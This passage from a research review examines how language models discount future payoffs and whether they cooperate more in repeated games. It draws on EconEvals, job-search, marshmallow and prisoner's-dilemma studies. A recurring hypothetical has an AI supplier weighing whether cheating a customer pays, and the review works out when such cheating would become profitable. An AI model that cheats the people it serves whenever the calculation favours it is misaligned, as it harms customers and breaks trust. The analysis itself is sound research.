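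- The reliability score is 1 minus the distance that remains between the two. A perfect step scores 1. A model that tossed a coin every time would still score about 0.5, so a score of 0.8 is less impressive than it sounds.
- The competency score comes from a separate test in which the prompt states the user's interest rate. It is the share of correct choices when the later sum is close to the cutoff.

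The table gives the implied annual interest rate for each delay and for all the delays together.

| Model | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years | Overall | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.2% | 11.1% | 9.9% | 12.6% | 11.4% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.1% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 8.3% | 6.9% | 0.87 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 8.4% | 5.9% | 5.8% | 8.5% | 7.5% | 0.88 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 6.6% | 5.9% | 4.4% | 6.9% | 5.5% | 0.82 |
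| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.6% | 6.9% | 5.7% | 9.0% | 6.8% | 0.91 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% | 5.3% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 12.4% | 4.8% | 7.3% | 5.6% | 7.4% | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.8% | 3.8% | 5.2% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.8% | 5.2% | 5.3% | 5.5% | 5.4% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% | 11.3% | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 6.7% | 0.87 |
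| GPT-4.1 | 5.8% | 4.3% | 3.3% | 4.8% | 4.1% | 0.94 |
| o4-mini | 3.1% | 4.1% | 3.7% | 4.7% | 3.9% | 0.94 |
| GPT-5 mini | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.4% | 3.9% | 3.8% | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 0.98 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 8.4% | 5.7% | 6.4% | 5.6% | 5.9% | 0.88 |

Fourteen of the sixteen overall rates lie between 3.8% and 7.5%, which is roughly what people can earn by saving or investing. Newer models tend to have higher reliability scores. Competency was at least 0.94 for the fifteen models tested on it, so they could do the arithmetic. Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with six models, giving the user one of 36 names. The name had no significant effect, while the choice of model accounted for 97.9% of the variation in the implied rates.

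The models may just be applying a market rate they learned in training. The competency test can't rule this out, because it gives the model the rate the user wants. A better test would give only the rate banks currently pay and leave out what the user wants.

### Do the rates fall as the delay grows?

The table gives slight evidence of hyperbolic discounting, since nine of the sixteen models have their highest discount rate at one month. But only Gemini 3 Pro Preview's rate falls with each longer delay, and twelve models have a higher rate at five years than at one year, which a hyperbolic curve cannot produce.

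Even Gemini 3 Pro Preview doesn't fit the hyperbolic formula well. Its annualized one-month rate of 24.8% means it treats $100 now and about $102.09 in a month as equal. The hyperbolic curve through that point has k = 0.25 per year and implies rates of 23.6% at six months, 22.4% at one year and 16.2% at five years. The measured rates are 12.4%, 12.0% and 9.0%. A constant rate of 9% plus a one-time charge of $1.34 for any wait fits much better, giving 11.5%, 10.2% and 9.2%.

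Fish and colleagues suggest something similar, that the models may be allowing for the trouble of switching to a later payment. They quote one of Gemini 3 Pro Preview's explanations for taking $100 now over $105 in a month, which mentions that the payer might default, that the user might forget to claim the money, and that $5 is too little to justify keeping track of the debt. These reasons concern risk and inconvenience, so they would apply even to a perfectly patient person. An experimenter could test the explanation by offering $10,000 instead of $100. A charge of a dollar or two would then be negligible and the one-month rate should drop to about 9%, whereas a true hyperbolic discounter would keep its high rate.

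The one-month figures also make small differences look large. GPT-5's rate of 5.4% and GPT-4o's rate of 12.7% correspond to indifference points of $100.45 and $101.06. GPT-5 seems to follow the market and GPT-4o seems impatient because of a 61-cent difference.

Differences of this size would hardly matter for the supplier in the earlier example. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's one-month answers imply the same patience as in that example, 0.98 a month. At that level, cheating would become profitable once the monthly risk of losing the customer reached about 18%. With GPT-5's patience, that threshold would rise only to just under 20%. Even at the 119% annual discount rate that Goli and Singh estimated for GPT-4, it is about 15%, because a year's discounting is spread over twelve orders. If a model's choices about money carried over to its dealings with customers, the customer's loyalty would matter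 far more than the model's patience. The estimates would matter a great deal if the customer ordered only once a year. An agent with a 119% discount rate has a yearly δ of 0.46, well below the required 0.8, and would cheat even a customer who was certain to stay.

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the change since 2023 probably comes from better models. GPT-3.5 ignored the amounts, and most of the models that Ross and colleagues tested failed elementary checks, while nearly all of those in EconEvals behave consistently. But the prompts also changed. Goli and Singh asked models to answer as survey participants, which invites them to imitate people, who often give impatient answers in surveys. Fish and colleagues asked models to decide on a user's behalf, which is closer to a request for financial advice. They also always asked for reasoning, which by itself had made GPT-4 noticeably more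 patient.

The evidence doesn't show how much of the fall from more than 100% came from the change in models and how much from the new wording. The oldest models in EconEvals, from 2024, already have overall rates of about 7% to 11% with the new prompt, so if the change in models caused the fall, it happened between GPT-4 and those models. Giving one model both prompts would help separate the two causes.

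GPT-4o appears in two of the studies, which allows a partial comparison. Mazeika and colleagues asked which state of the world the model would prefer, allowed no reasoning, and found that a hyperbolic curve fit its answers closely. In EconEvals, its discount rate drops from 12.7% at one month to 6.4% at six months and then stays near 6%, whereas a hyperbolic curve through the one-month answer would still be at about 10% after five years.

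The range of offers explains less of the difference between the two studies' results than one might expect. Goli and Singh's offers went up to 200% a year, while EconEvals offered at most $120 in a year instead of $100 now. A model that required 119% a year would have taken the $100 every time and scored at or near the 20% maximum overall, but no model came close.

All of these studies depend on indifference points, which are also where a model's choices are least stable. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments that differed in risk and return. Moving an option within the list, or adding a third option that was plainly worse, changed how strongly a model favored one investment. The ranking mostly stayed the same, and the effect was visible only when the model was close to indifferent. Their experiment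 concerned risk, but if choices about delay work the same way, small changes in presentation could change a model's measured interest rate without changing its clear preferences. Goli and Singh and the EconEvals team reversed the order of the options in half of their trials, which removes one source of this error.

### Models released in 2026

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found that newer language models discount future money three to eight times less steeply than people do on a standard questionnaire. Earlier studies, by Goli and Singh and by Ross and colleagues, had both reported that models discount more steeply than people.

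They also gave 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. Some prompts added a deadline. When it was one to five years away, only the smaller sum could arrive in time, so that was the right choice however patient the model was. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chose the larger sum about half the time. Its choice depended on the order of the options and hardly at all on the amounts. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude models were right at least 95% of the time, though the smaller Claude models seemed to rely on a simple rule that failed at longer horizons.

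*A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4-Mini, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2. It adapted a method from *Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, 2025), in which a model decides for a user whether to accept money for waiting longer at an appointment. The 2026 study varied the user's country and looked for the payment at which each model began to accept an hour's delay. For users in Europe, that payment averaged $6.30 with GLM-5.2 and $20.70 with Claude Haiku 4.5.

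This is a price for inconvenience and has little to do with discounting. Even at a discount rate of 100% a year, receiving $25 an hour late costs about a fifth of a cent. The answers of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 closely followed average income in the user's country, as if the models were estimating an hourly wage. A measure of how patient people are in each country explained much less of the variation. The prompt's wording still affected some models' answers. Under two versions, Mistral Large 3's average price for each continent was between $9 and $18. Under a third, its price was $25, the highest amount on offer, for all 193 countries.

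## Do their time preferences hold when the task changes?

A question about $100 now or $105 in a year gives both sums and the delay, so a model only has to compare them. A model acting as a supplier and tempted to cut corners has to estimate what it would lose later and how likely that loss is. If a model's answers about money come from a stable discount factor, the same factor should explain its choices when it has to work out the trade-off itself. Researchers have found little sign of this in small models and have barely tested the strongest ones.

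### A worker who can refuse a job

*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) used a standard economic problem that John McCall published in 1970. An unemployed worker receives a benefit each day, along with one job offer at a random wage. The worker can accept and earn that wage every day from then on, or refuse, keep the benefit for another day and get a new offer the next day. Each day there is also a fixed chance that the worker dies and all income stops. The researchers offered each model many different wages to find its reservation wage, the lowest it would accept.

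A patient worker holds out for a high wage, because a better job pays off for a long time, so the reservation wage reveals a discount factor. Call the reservation wage R and the benefit b. Turning down an offer of exactly R costs the worker R − b today. In return, tomorrow's offer w may be higher than R, and the worker would then earn the difference every day from tomorrow on. At the reservation wage, the cost and the expected gain are equal:

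R − b = δ/(1−δ) × (average of w − R, counting offers below R as zero).

The factor δ/(1−δ) is the one from the supplier's calculation, and δ is again patience multiplied by the chance of continuing, which here means surviving another day. Suppose the benefit is 100 and offers follow a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The formula then gives these reservation wages:

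| δ per day | Reservation wage |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 102 |
| 0.5 | 106 |
| 0.8 | 113 |
| 0.9 | 118 |
| 0.99 | 134 |

The model's instructions were to maximize its lifetime income, and the prompt gave the daily chance of death. Together these determine how patient it should be. A worker who wants only the largest total counts every day's wage in full, so its δ is the chance of surviving another day. In the example, it should hold out for 134 when the daily risk is 1% and for 118 when the risk is 10%.

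The models mostly behaved as if δ were far lower. The average implied discount factor was between about 0.2 and 0.8, depending on the model and the wording. At a daily factor of 0.8, $100 a month from now is worth 12 cents today. The models in EconEvals, by contrast, were indifferent between $100 now and at most about $102 in a month. No model took part in both studies, so differences between the models could explain part of the gap. Cook and colleagues interpret their factors as patience, but the models were told to maximize lifetime income, so impatience should not have affected their choices. A low factor in this task is better evidence that the model failed to solve the problem than that it prefers its income early.

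The factors also varied a lot for the same model and wording, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 as the benefit, the wages and the risk of death changed. For the supplier, a factor of 0.25 would make the customer's future orders worth about 3, and a factor of 0.75 would make them worth 30. Part of this variation comes from the method, though, because reservation wages between 102 and 113 in the table cover the whole range of factors from 0.2 to 0.8. A change of a few dollars in a model's reservation wage can therefore look like a large change in its patience.

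The reservation wages themselves are therefore more informative. They rose with the benefit and with the average offer, as they should. For Gemma 3, a Google model, a one-standard-deviation increase in the average offer raised the reservation wage by about 30, while a one-standard-deviation increase in the chance of death lowered it by 0.3. For seven of the eight models, the researchers could not distinguish the effect of the chance of death from zero. For the eighth, OLMo 2, a higher chance of death raised the reservation wage, when it should have lowered it.

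A flat response doesn't by itself prove that a model ignored the risk. A worker with a patience of 0.5 gives the future so little weight that it would lower its reservation wage by less than 1 if the risk rose from 1% to 10%. But a simpler explanation is that the models only compared each offer with the average offer. If a model accepts anything above the average of 100, the formula will assign it a discount factor of 0.5 when the benefit is 92 and 0.8 when the benefit is 68, even though the model has none.

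If models use such a rule, their implied factors should fall as the benefit increases and rise as the average offer increases. The estimates for Mistral Small 3.2 and all three versions of Microsoft's Phi 4 followed both patterns. Gemma 3's did not, so the rule can't explain all the results.

No discount factor can explain some of the models' choices. Nearly every model sometimes accepted a permanent wage below the benefit, which leaves the worker worse off every day. Mistral v0.3, the smallest model, accepted almost any offer. Gemma 3 nearly always had a clear reservation wage, but in about a fifth of cases no discount factor could explain that wage. The two versions of Phi 4 with extra training in reasoning were less consistent than the ordinary version.

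### The same problem as a market

In early tests, many of the models recognized McCall's problem from the economics literature, so Cook and colleagues rewrote it. In one version, the model owns a financial asset that pays a fixed dividend, and buyers offer a different regular payment in exchange, until the market collapses. The dividend replaces the benefit and the collapse replaces death, so the mathematics is the same. However, the implied discount factors differed, as these estimates for a typical case show.

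| Model | Worded as an asset sale | Worded as a job search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| Phi 4 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 0.46 | 0.46 |

A third version, about selling an ordinary good, gave 0.14 for Mistral Small 3.2 and 0.24 for Phi 4. The job wording may make a model look more patient by prompting it to recall the textbook solution. That would fit the results for four of the seven models, but Phi 4 and OLMo 2 became much less patient with the same wording, and the researchers leave the question open.

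This is a clear failure of the wording test. It would matter in practice because an owner could describe the same customer either as an account to look after or as an asset that yields income. If a model's δ really moved from 0.64 to 0.18, the value of the supplier's future orders would drop from about 18 to about 2.

All of these were open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), small enough to run on modest hardware. The researchers left out closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude because others could not reproduce the results. Much stronger models can probably do the calculation, since nearly all those in EconEvals could apply an interest rate stated in the prompt. But we can't tell from the job-search study whether they would do it without a hint that the problem calls for it.

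### One questionnaire, several answers

The method of asking can change the result even when the task is only to choose between sums of money. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave models the psychologist Kris Kirby's questionnaire, which has 27 choices between a sum today and a larger sum some days later. The answers are used to estimate k, which measures how steeply a payment's value falls with delay along a hyperbolic curve. For people without a drug addiction, k is about 0.013 per day, so a payment loses half its value after 77 days. One small Qwen3 model scored 0.0025. Another small Qwen3 model, a Gemini model and a Claude model all scored 0.0016, at which a payment takes 625 days to lose half its value.

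A k of 0.0016 is patient by human standards but impatient compared with the models in EconEvals. It makes $100 now worth the same as about $158 in a year, while none of the EconEvals models wanted more than about $112 to wait that long. The roles in the prompts may explain some of the difference. The Qwen models answered as a 35-year-old with a stable job, while the EconEvals models decided on behalf of a user.

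Some questionnaires can't detect this kind of patience. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, the smallest reward for waiting, 20 cents in four weeks instead of 19 cents in one week, implies an interest rate of more than 140% a year.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues then tested the two Qwen3 models with a second method. They kept each question's immediate sum and delay but varied the later sum, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find the point where the model switched from one sum to the other. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the switching points implied an average k of 0.076, thirty times the estimate from the questionnaire, and on one question k was 0.657. When the model reasoned before answering, it switched on only 10 of the 27 questions. It turned down $620 in a week for $31 today because the $31 gave "immediate access to the money".

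When it answered directly, the 8-billion-parameter model switched between taking the money now and waiting on only 8 of the questions. The researchers treat a missing switching point as extreme impatience, but a model that always waits, whatever the amount, would never switch either. While playing a patient in drug treatment, this model once chose to wait 117 days for the same $54 it could have had immediately.

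In some cases the reasoning had no visible connection with the choice. Playing the same patient, the smaller model explained why it would prefer $47 today to $924 later, and chose the $47. When the later sum was $925, it gave almost the same explanation but chose to wait. A discount rate calculated by treating $925 as the indifference point would not reflect anything the model had weighed.

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) offered models sums of up to $85 after delays of up to 180 days and estimated how the chance of waiting depended on the delay and on the extra money. Qwen3-4B needed less extra money to choose longer delays, as if waiting were a benefit. Most of the other models, including versions of Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3, also failed to show the expected pattern. The clearest exception was Qwen3-8B, which needed more money for longer delays, although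 how much more depended on whether it reasoned first.

These results suggest that many small models fail the first coherence test, which requires that a shorter wait never make an option less attractive. The evidence is indirect because the researchers fitted a simple surface on which delay and extra money have constant effects, which can misdescribe a model that uses a cutoff. Tak and colleagues also tested more general kinds of consistency, such as whether a model that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Models did better on these tests when they reasoned before answering, but being consistent in general evidently didn't make their choices about delay sensible.

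### Waiting minute by minute

In the studies so far, agents made a single decision at a time, but an agent in a long relationship faces the same temptation repeatedly. Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026), in *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, adapted the Stanford marshmallow experiment, in which a child can have one treat now or two after a wait. Their agents could eat a marshmallow at any minute for a reward of 1 or hold out for 20 minutes and receive 2. The wait was simulated, with each prompt telling the agent that another minute had passed. In 19,200 runs with a single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 75.9% of the agents waited to the end, 12.5% ate at once, and the rest ate later.

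Some agents (11.6%) waited at first and ate later, and no fixed discount function can explain that. An agent that thinks two marshmallows are worth a 20-minute wait should be even more willing to wait once only ten minutes remain. This is true even of a hyperbolic or present-biased agent, because the treat on offer stays the same while the wait gets shorter.

Random slips can explain this. Among the agents that got past the first decision, an average error rate of about 0.75% a minute would be enough. Small errors add up when a temptation keeps returning, so a supplier with an error rate of about 0.75% a month would have about a 36% chance of letting its customer down at least once in five years, however patient it was.

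However, the slips were spread very unevenly, because most of the agents were told to play a role. The odds of eating in a given minute were 66 times as high for an agent playing a child as for one playing an adult, and also much higher for agents that "craved" sweets than for those with a neutral attitude. A model that convincingly plays an impatient child is following its instructions. When the researchers removed both age and craving from the prompt, almost every agent waited to the end.

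Two other results are harder to explain as role-play. Agents that could see what their peers had done were more likely to eat than isolated ones. Agents that had to ask themselves a question before each decision had 42% higher odds of eating than agents that could skip it, although the researchers had expected the extra reflection to help. The experiment used only one small model and one pair of rewards, so it doesn't show whether either effect is general.

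### Stronger models reason better about time

A bad choice about the future can come from a failure of reasoning or from the lack of a stable preference. The investment experiment by Rios-Sialer and colleagues helps to separate the two. It offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum ($100,000, $300,000 or $500,000) in ten years. Some prompts tested reasoning by setting a deadline that fell before the larger sum would arrive, while those with no deadline tested preference. The 960 prompts also varied the order of the options, the labels and the description of the situation.

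| Model | Chose the later sum, no deadline: sooner option listed first | Chose the later sum, no deadline: later option listed first | Correct with a deadline of 1–5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (original) | 100% | 98% | 24% |
| Qwen3-4B (July 2025 version) | 92% | 100% | about 50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 23% | 95–100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94% | 17% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 92% | 100% |
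| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 83% | about 99% |

Both versions of Qwen3-4B had a stable preference for the larger sum but failed to identify when it was useless. With a deadline, the July 2025 version mostly picked the option listed first. Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled the deadlines perfectly, but without one it mostly chose whichever option was listed second. Its overall figure of 55% for the later sum is an effect of this ordering rather than a moderate preference.

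Rios-Sialer and colleagues suspect that the Claude models choose the sooner sum whenever the deadline is under ten years, without really reasoning about deadlines. That rule would give the right answer for every deadline of one to five years in the experiment, so success there can't rule it out. As evidence for the rule, the smaller Claude models became sensitive to order again when the deadline was 20 or 50 years away, even though the larger sum would arrive in plenty of time, but Opus 4.7 did not. Moving the larger payment from ten years to three would be a better test, since a model following the ten-year rule would then get a five-year deadline wrong.

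The reasoning failures shrink in stronger models, which are also more sensitive to the amount. With no deadline, GPT-5.4 chose the later sum in 62.5% of cases when it was $100,000 and in every case when it was $300,000 or more. But turning $20,000 into $100,000 over nine and a half years is a return of about 18% a year, and a model with the discount rate of roughly 5% a year that EconEvals found for GPT-5 would always accept it. GPT-5.4 may have been allowing for the risk of a ten-year investment, which hardly arises in the $100 questions.

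Order effects shrink less reliably as models become more capable. They are small in Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 but very large in Sonnet 4.6, an otherwise capable model. Changing the description of the situation also changed the share of choices for the later option, by more than 20 percentage points in some of the 30 models.

There is little evidence about strong models on the two tests most relevant to relationships. None of these studies estimated a frontier model's discount factor in one task and used it to predict the same model's behavior in another. Only the job-search study stated a chance that everything would end, and it included no frontier models.

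In the supplier's game, an agent that never thinks about next month and an agent that thinks about it but doesn't care will both take the 40. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tries to tell them apart statistically. It fits a discount factor to a model's choices, and a separate probability that the model looks only one step ahead. This allows for an agent that plans carefully in some rounds and not at all in others, which a discount factor alone can't describe.

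They applied the method to three games in which each player's own interest conflicts with the group's, such as drawing on a shared resource. They also gave the models 15 standard tests of how much weight they gave to their own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. The models' preferences in those tests did not consistently predict how they played, but a description fitted to one game helped predict their choices in the others. The standard tests didn't cover patience. If patience works the same way, a model's record in one repeated game would be a better guide to how it will treat a customer than its answers about $100 now or later.

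## Do agents cooperate more when they expect to meet again?

In the supplier's game, an agent with a patience of 0.98 a month should serve a customer well if the relationship has a 10% chance of ending each month, and should cheat if the chance is 25%. An experimenter can test for this response by changing the chance of another round while keeping the payoffs and instructions the same. Recent language models cooperate much more in repeated games than in single rounds, but there is little evidence that they cooperate more as the next round becomes more likely. The clearest exception is Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which cooperated in most rounds when the game was likely to continue and almost never when it was likely to end.

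### Dal Bó's experiment, with people and with models

Players might cooperate more in longer games for reasons unrelated to the future, such as having more time to get used to each other. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), Pedro Dal Bó therefore compared games of the same expected length. In some, a die roll after each round decided whether the pair would play on, with a probability δ of 0, 1/2 or 3/4. These games last 1/(1−δ) rounds on average, which is one, two or four rounds. In the others, the players knew that there would be exactly one, two or four rounds. Nobody played a second game with the same partner, so cheating one partner could not make the next one less cooperative.

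People cooperated in 38% of rounds when each round had a 3/4 chance of being followed by another, but in only 21% when they knew there would be four rounds. The expected length was the same, so the difference must come from what players expected to happen later. The survey by Dal Bó and Fréchette found that people respond more strongly to the chance of another round as they gain experience.

Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, gave Dal Bó's design to six language models. The prompt told each model that it was a UCLA undergraduate who would earn a dollar for every 200 points. Players got 65 points each if both cooperated and 35 each if both defected. A player who defected alone got 100 and left the other with 10. Against Grim, a strategy that defects forever after the other player's first defection, defecting gains 35 points once and loses 30 in every later round. Cooperation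 can therefore last if δ, the chance of another round, is at least 35/65, or about 0.54. A chance of 3/4 is above that threshold, and 1/2 is slightly below it.

The table shows the percentage of choices that were cooperative.

| Condition | People | All six models | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 round | 10 | 16 | 22 | 13 | 38 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
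| Exactly 2 rounds | 10 | 21 | 38 | 25 | 25 | 3 | 0 | 38 |
| Exactly 4 rounds | 21 | 24 | 47 | 21 | 31 | 3 | 2 | 41 |
| Die, δ = 0 | 9 | 33 | 31 | 3 | 100 | 3 | 0 | 63 |
| Die, δ = 1/2 | 27 | 38 | 48 | 23 | 100 | 9 | 2 | 65 |
| Die, δ = 3/4 | 38 | 38 | 37 | 14 | 99 | 4 | 1 | 66 |

When the chance of another round rose from 1/2 to 3/4, people cooperated about ten percentage points more. No model's cooperation rate rose by as much as one point, and the rates for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 fell by about ten points.

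The two Claude models behaved differently in two games with identical incentives. One game lasted exactly one round, and the other used a die roll that was certain to end it after one round. People treated the two games alike, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated 38% of the time in the first and always in the second. Zheng and colleagues suggest that language models overreact to wording that evokes the future. Their figures support this mainly for Claude, since the two Claude models account for nearly all of the gap between the two conditions in the six-model average. Each of these one-round figures is based on only 32 choices, but the difference between 12 and 32 cooperative choices is too large to be noise.

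Claude 3.5 Sonnet also cooperated in 99% of rounds at δ = 3/4, even though its partners included models that almost always defected, so it can hardly have retaliated. The shadow of the future encourages cooperation only if a partner would respond to betrayal, so a calculating agent that recognised that its partner would not retaliate would defect every time.

These averages may not fully show how agents respond to δ. Longer games have more rounds after someone has defected, and retaliation in those rounds lowers the average even if players started out more willing to cooperate. With o1 and DeepSeek-R1 in the group, there were probably many defections to retaliate against. First-round choices would be a cleaner measure because players have no earlier moves to react to.

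### Gemini and GPT in tournaments

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, also varied the chance that a match would continue. In their tournaments, language models played the prisoner's dilemma against each other and against ten simple programs, including Grim and Tit for Tat (which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move). Strategies gained or lost copies in the next phase depending on how well they scored. Payne and Alloui-Cros prompted the models to maximise their total score and told them the chance that the match would end after each round, which was 10%, 25% or 75%.

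The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, as in the first section's example, so Grim can sustain cooperation if δ is at least 1/2. If the game has a 10% or 25% chance of ending after each round, δ is 0.9 or 0.75, both above the threshold. If the chance is 75%, δ is 0.25 and the expected number of further rounds is only a third. A player who defects on a cooperative partner then gains 2 at once and can expect to lose at most about 0.67 later.

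The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated overall and after each outcome of the previous round.

| Model | δ | Overall | After both cooperated | After only the partner defected | After only the model defected | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.90 | 85.2% | 99.2% | 3.4% | 20.2% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.75 | 76.8% | 98.1% | 1.7% | 12.8% | 12.2% |
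| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.25 | 2.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.90 | 87.6% | 99.2% | 15.5% | 33.3% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.75 | 87.1% | 99.5% | 18.5% | 55.9% | 16.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.25 | 95.7% | 100% | 16.7% | no cases | no cases |

Gemini's behaviour fits the theory well. It cooperated a little less at δ = 0.75 than at 0.9, and almost stopped cooperating at 0.25. By the end of the tournament at 0.25, it held 16 of the 24 places. But nobody tested a value between 0.25 and 0.75, so we know only that Gemini switches to defection somewhere in that range. A model that simply defects whenever a game is likely to end soon would also switch in that range.

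GPT-4o mini became more forgiving when the chance of a match ending rose to 75% (δ = 0.75), and it died out by the third phase. In one explanation, it noted the 75% chance of ending but still chose to cooperate because this "could foster trust" if the game continued. It retaliated in five of the six cases where a partner had defected on it and the match went on, so Payne and Alloui-Cros slightly overstate its cooperation when they call it pure and unconditional. The increase in forgiveness is also limited evidence, because the chance of cooperating after a partner's defection rose by only three percentage points and each tournament ran only once.

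The mix of opponents changed between and during tournaments, which affects any rate that depends on earlier rounds. This matters least at δ = 0.25, where about three-quarters of all moves are opening moves. The gap between 2.2% and 95.7% therefore mostly reflects how the two models treated partners they knew nothing about. However, both models are small and were surpassed long ago.

The models also had to explain each move, and Payne and Alloui-Cros had two other models code a tenth of the nearly 32,000 explanations. In the coded sample from the δ = 0.25 tournament, Gemini referred to how long the game would last in 146 of 148 explanations, and GPT-4o mini did so in three of ten. In one explanation, Gemini wrote that it expected four rounds, and it chose to cooperate. The expected length was actually 1.33 rounds, because 75% was the chance of the game ending after each round, not of it continuing.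 Payne and Alloui-Cros take the mistake as evidence that the written reasoning shaped the choice, since the correct figure would have favoured defection. This is only one case, but it does support their interpretation.

### Repetition, reputation and contracts

The prospect of meeting again is only one way to support cooperation. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared it with several others, using GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, and two weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. Every model played every other in four games:

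- In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation paid 2 each and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector got 3 and the other player 0.
- In the public goods game, three players chose whether to pay into a pot that grew by half and was then split equally.
- In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers named a price from 2 to 5, and each did best by slightly undercutting the other.
- In the trust game, one player decided whether to invest money with another, who decided whether to share the proceeds.

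The models first played each game once. In the repeated version, they kept the same partner, with δ = 0.8. In the reputation version, they got a new partner every round and saw what that partner had done in the last three rounds. In the contract version, they proposed binding payments that depended on what each player did, voted on the proposals, and could then accept or reject the winning one.

The table shows the average share of the possible gain from cooperation that the models achieved, where 0% is the payoff if everyone defects and 100% is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The second column gives the lowest δ at which cooperation can last if one defection ends it permanently, calculated as G/(G + v).

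| Game | Minimum δ | One round | Same partner | New partners, with reputation | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game | 0.63 | 9% | 89% | 67% | 78% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.50 | 10% | 77% | 41% | 84% |
| Public goods | 0.50 | 3% | 33% | 17% | 88% |
| Traveler's dilemma | 0.25 | 6% | 36% | 4% | 71% |
| Average | | 7% | 59% | 32% | 80% |

All the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time in a single round but cooperated about three-quarters of the time in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The newer models evidently don't share Claude 3.5 Sonnet's tendency to cooperate when there are no later rounds.

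However, the models cooperated far more in the trust game than in the traveler's dilemma, where cooperation is easier to sustain. Of the four games, the traveler's dilemma needs the lowest δ and the trust game needs the highest, so a calculation of future value can't explain the pattern. The number of players and options may explain it, since the public goods game has three players and the traveler's dilemma has four possible prices, which makes it harder to settle on a common plan.

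Contracts worked best on average, but a binding payment changes what a player earns in the current round, so it works even on an agent that gives the future no weight. Letting players hand over their decision to a mediator also did better than repetition, at 70% compared with 59%. Repetition's result is still fairly impressive, because it needs no enforcement. Its figure rose to 99% when Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which users gradually switched to whichever models earned more. Selection for high earnings therefore favoured cooperation under repetition, whereas in single rounds it removed the little cooperation there was.

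Reputation was a weak substitute for a lasting partner. The models did punish defection, defecting 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record yet, so a good record did little to win cooperation. Also telling the models how the partner's earlier partners had behaved reduced average cooperation from 32% to 23%. In theory, this information should help, because it shows whether a partner defected out of greed or to punish another defector.

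### Why did reputation work better with a shorter future?

Tewolde and colleagues also varied δ in the prisoner's dilemma. With their payoffs, the share of cooperative choices equals the average payoff minus 1, which gives these rates.

| δ | Same partner | Reputation: partner's record | Reputation: also earlier partners' records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 86% | 54% | 47% |
| 0.8 | 77% | 41% | 36% |
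| 0.9 | 84% | 32% | 41% |

With the same partner, cooperation hardly depended on δ. Tewolde and colleagues note that *Strategies of Cooperation and Defection in Five Large Language Models* (Pal and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result. This doesn't show that the models ignore the future, because all three values of δ are well above the threshold of 0.5. They are even above 2/3, the threshold for a player who thinks the partner is equally likely to play Grim or to always defect, so a player who calculates perfectly would cooperate at all three despite that doubt. To distinguish agents that weigh the future from agents that ignore it, a test needs values on both sides of the threshold.

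The reputation results are stranger. With the simpler record, cooperation fell steadily from 54% to 32% as the chance of future rounds (δ) rose, although a higher chance should strengthen the incentive to maintain a good reputation. With the fuller record, cooperation showed no steady trend.

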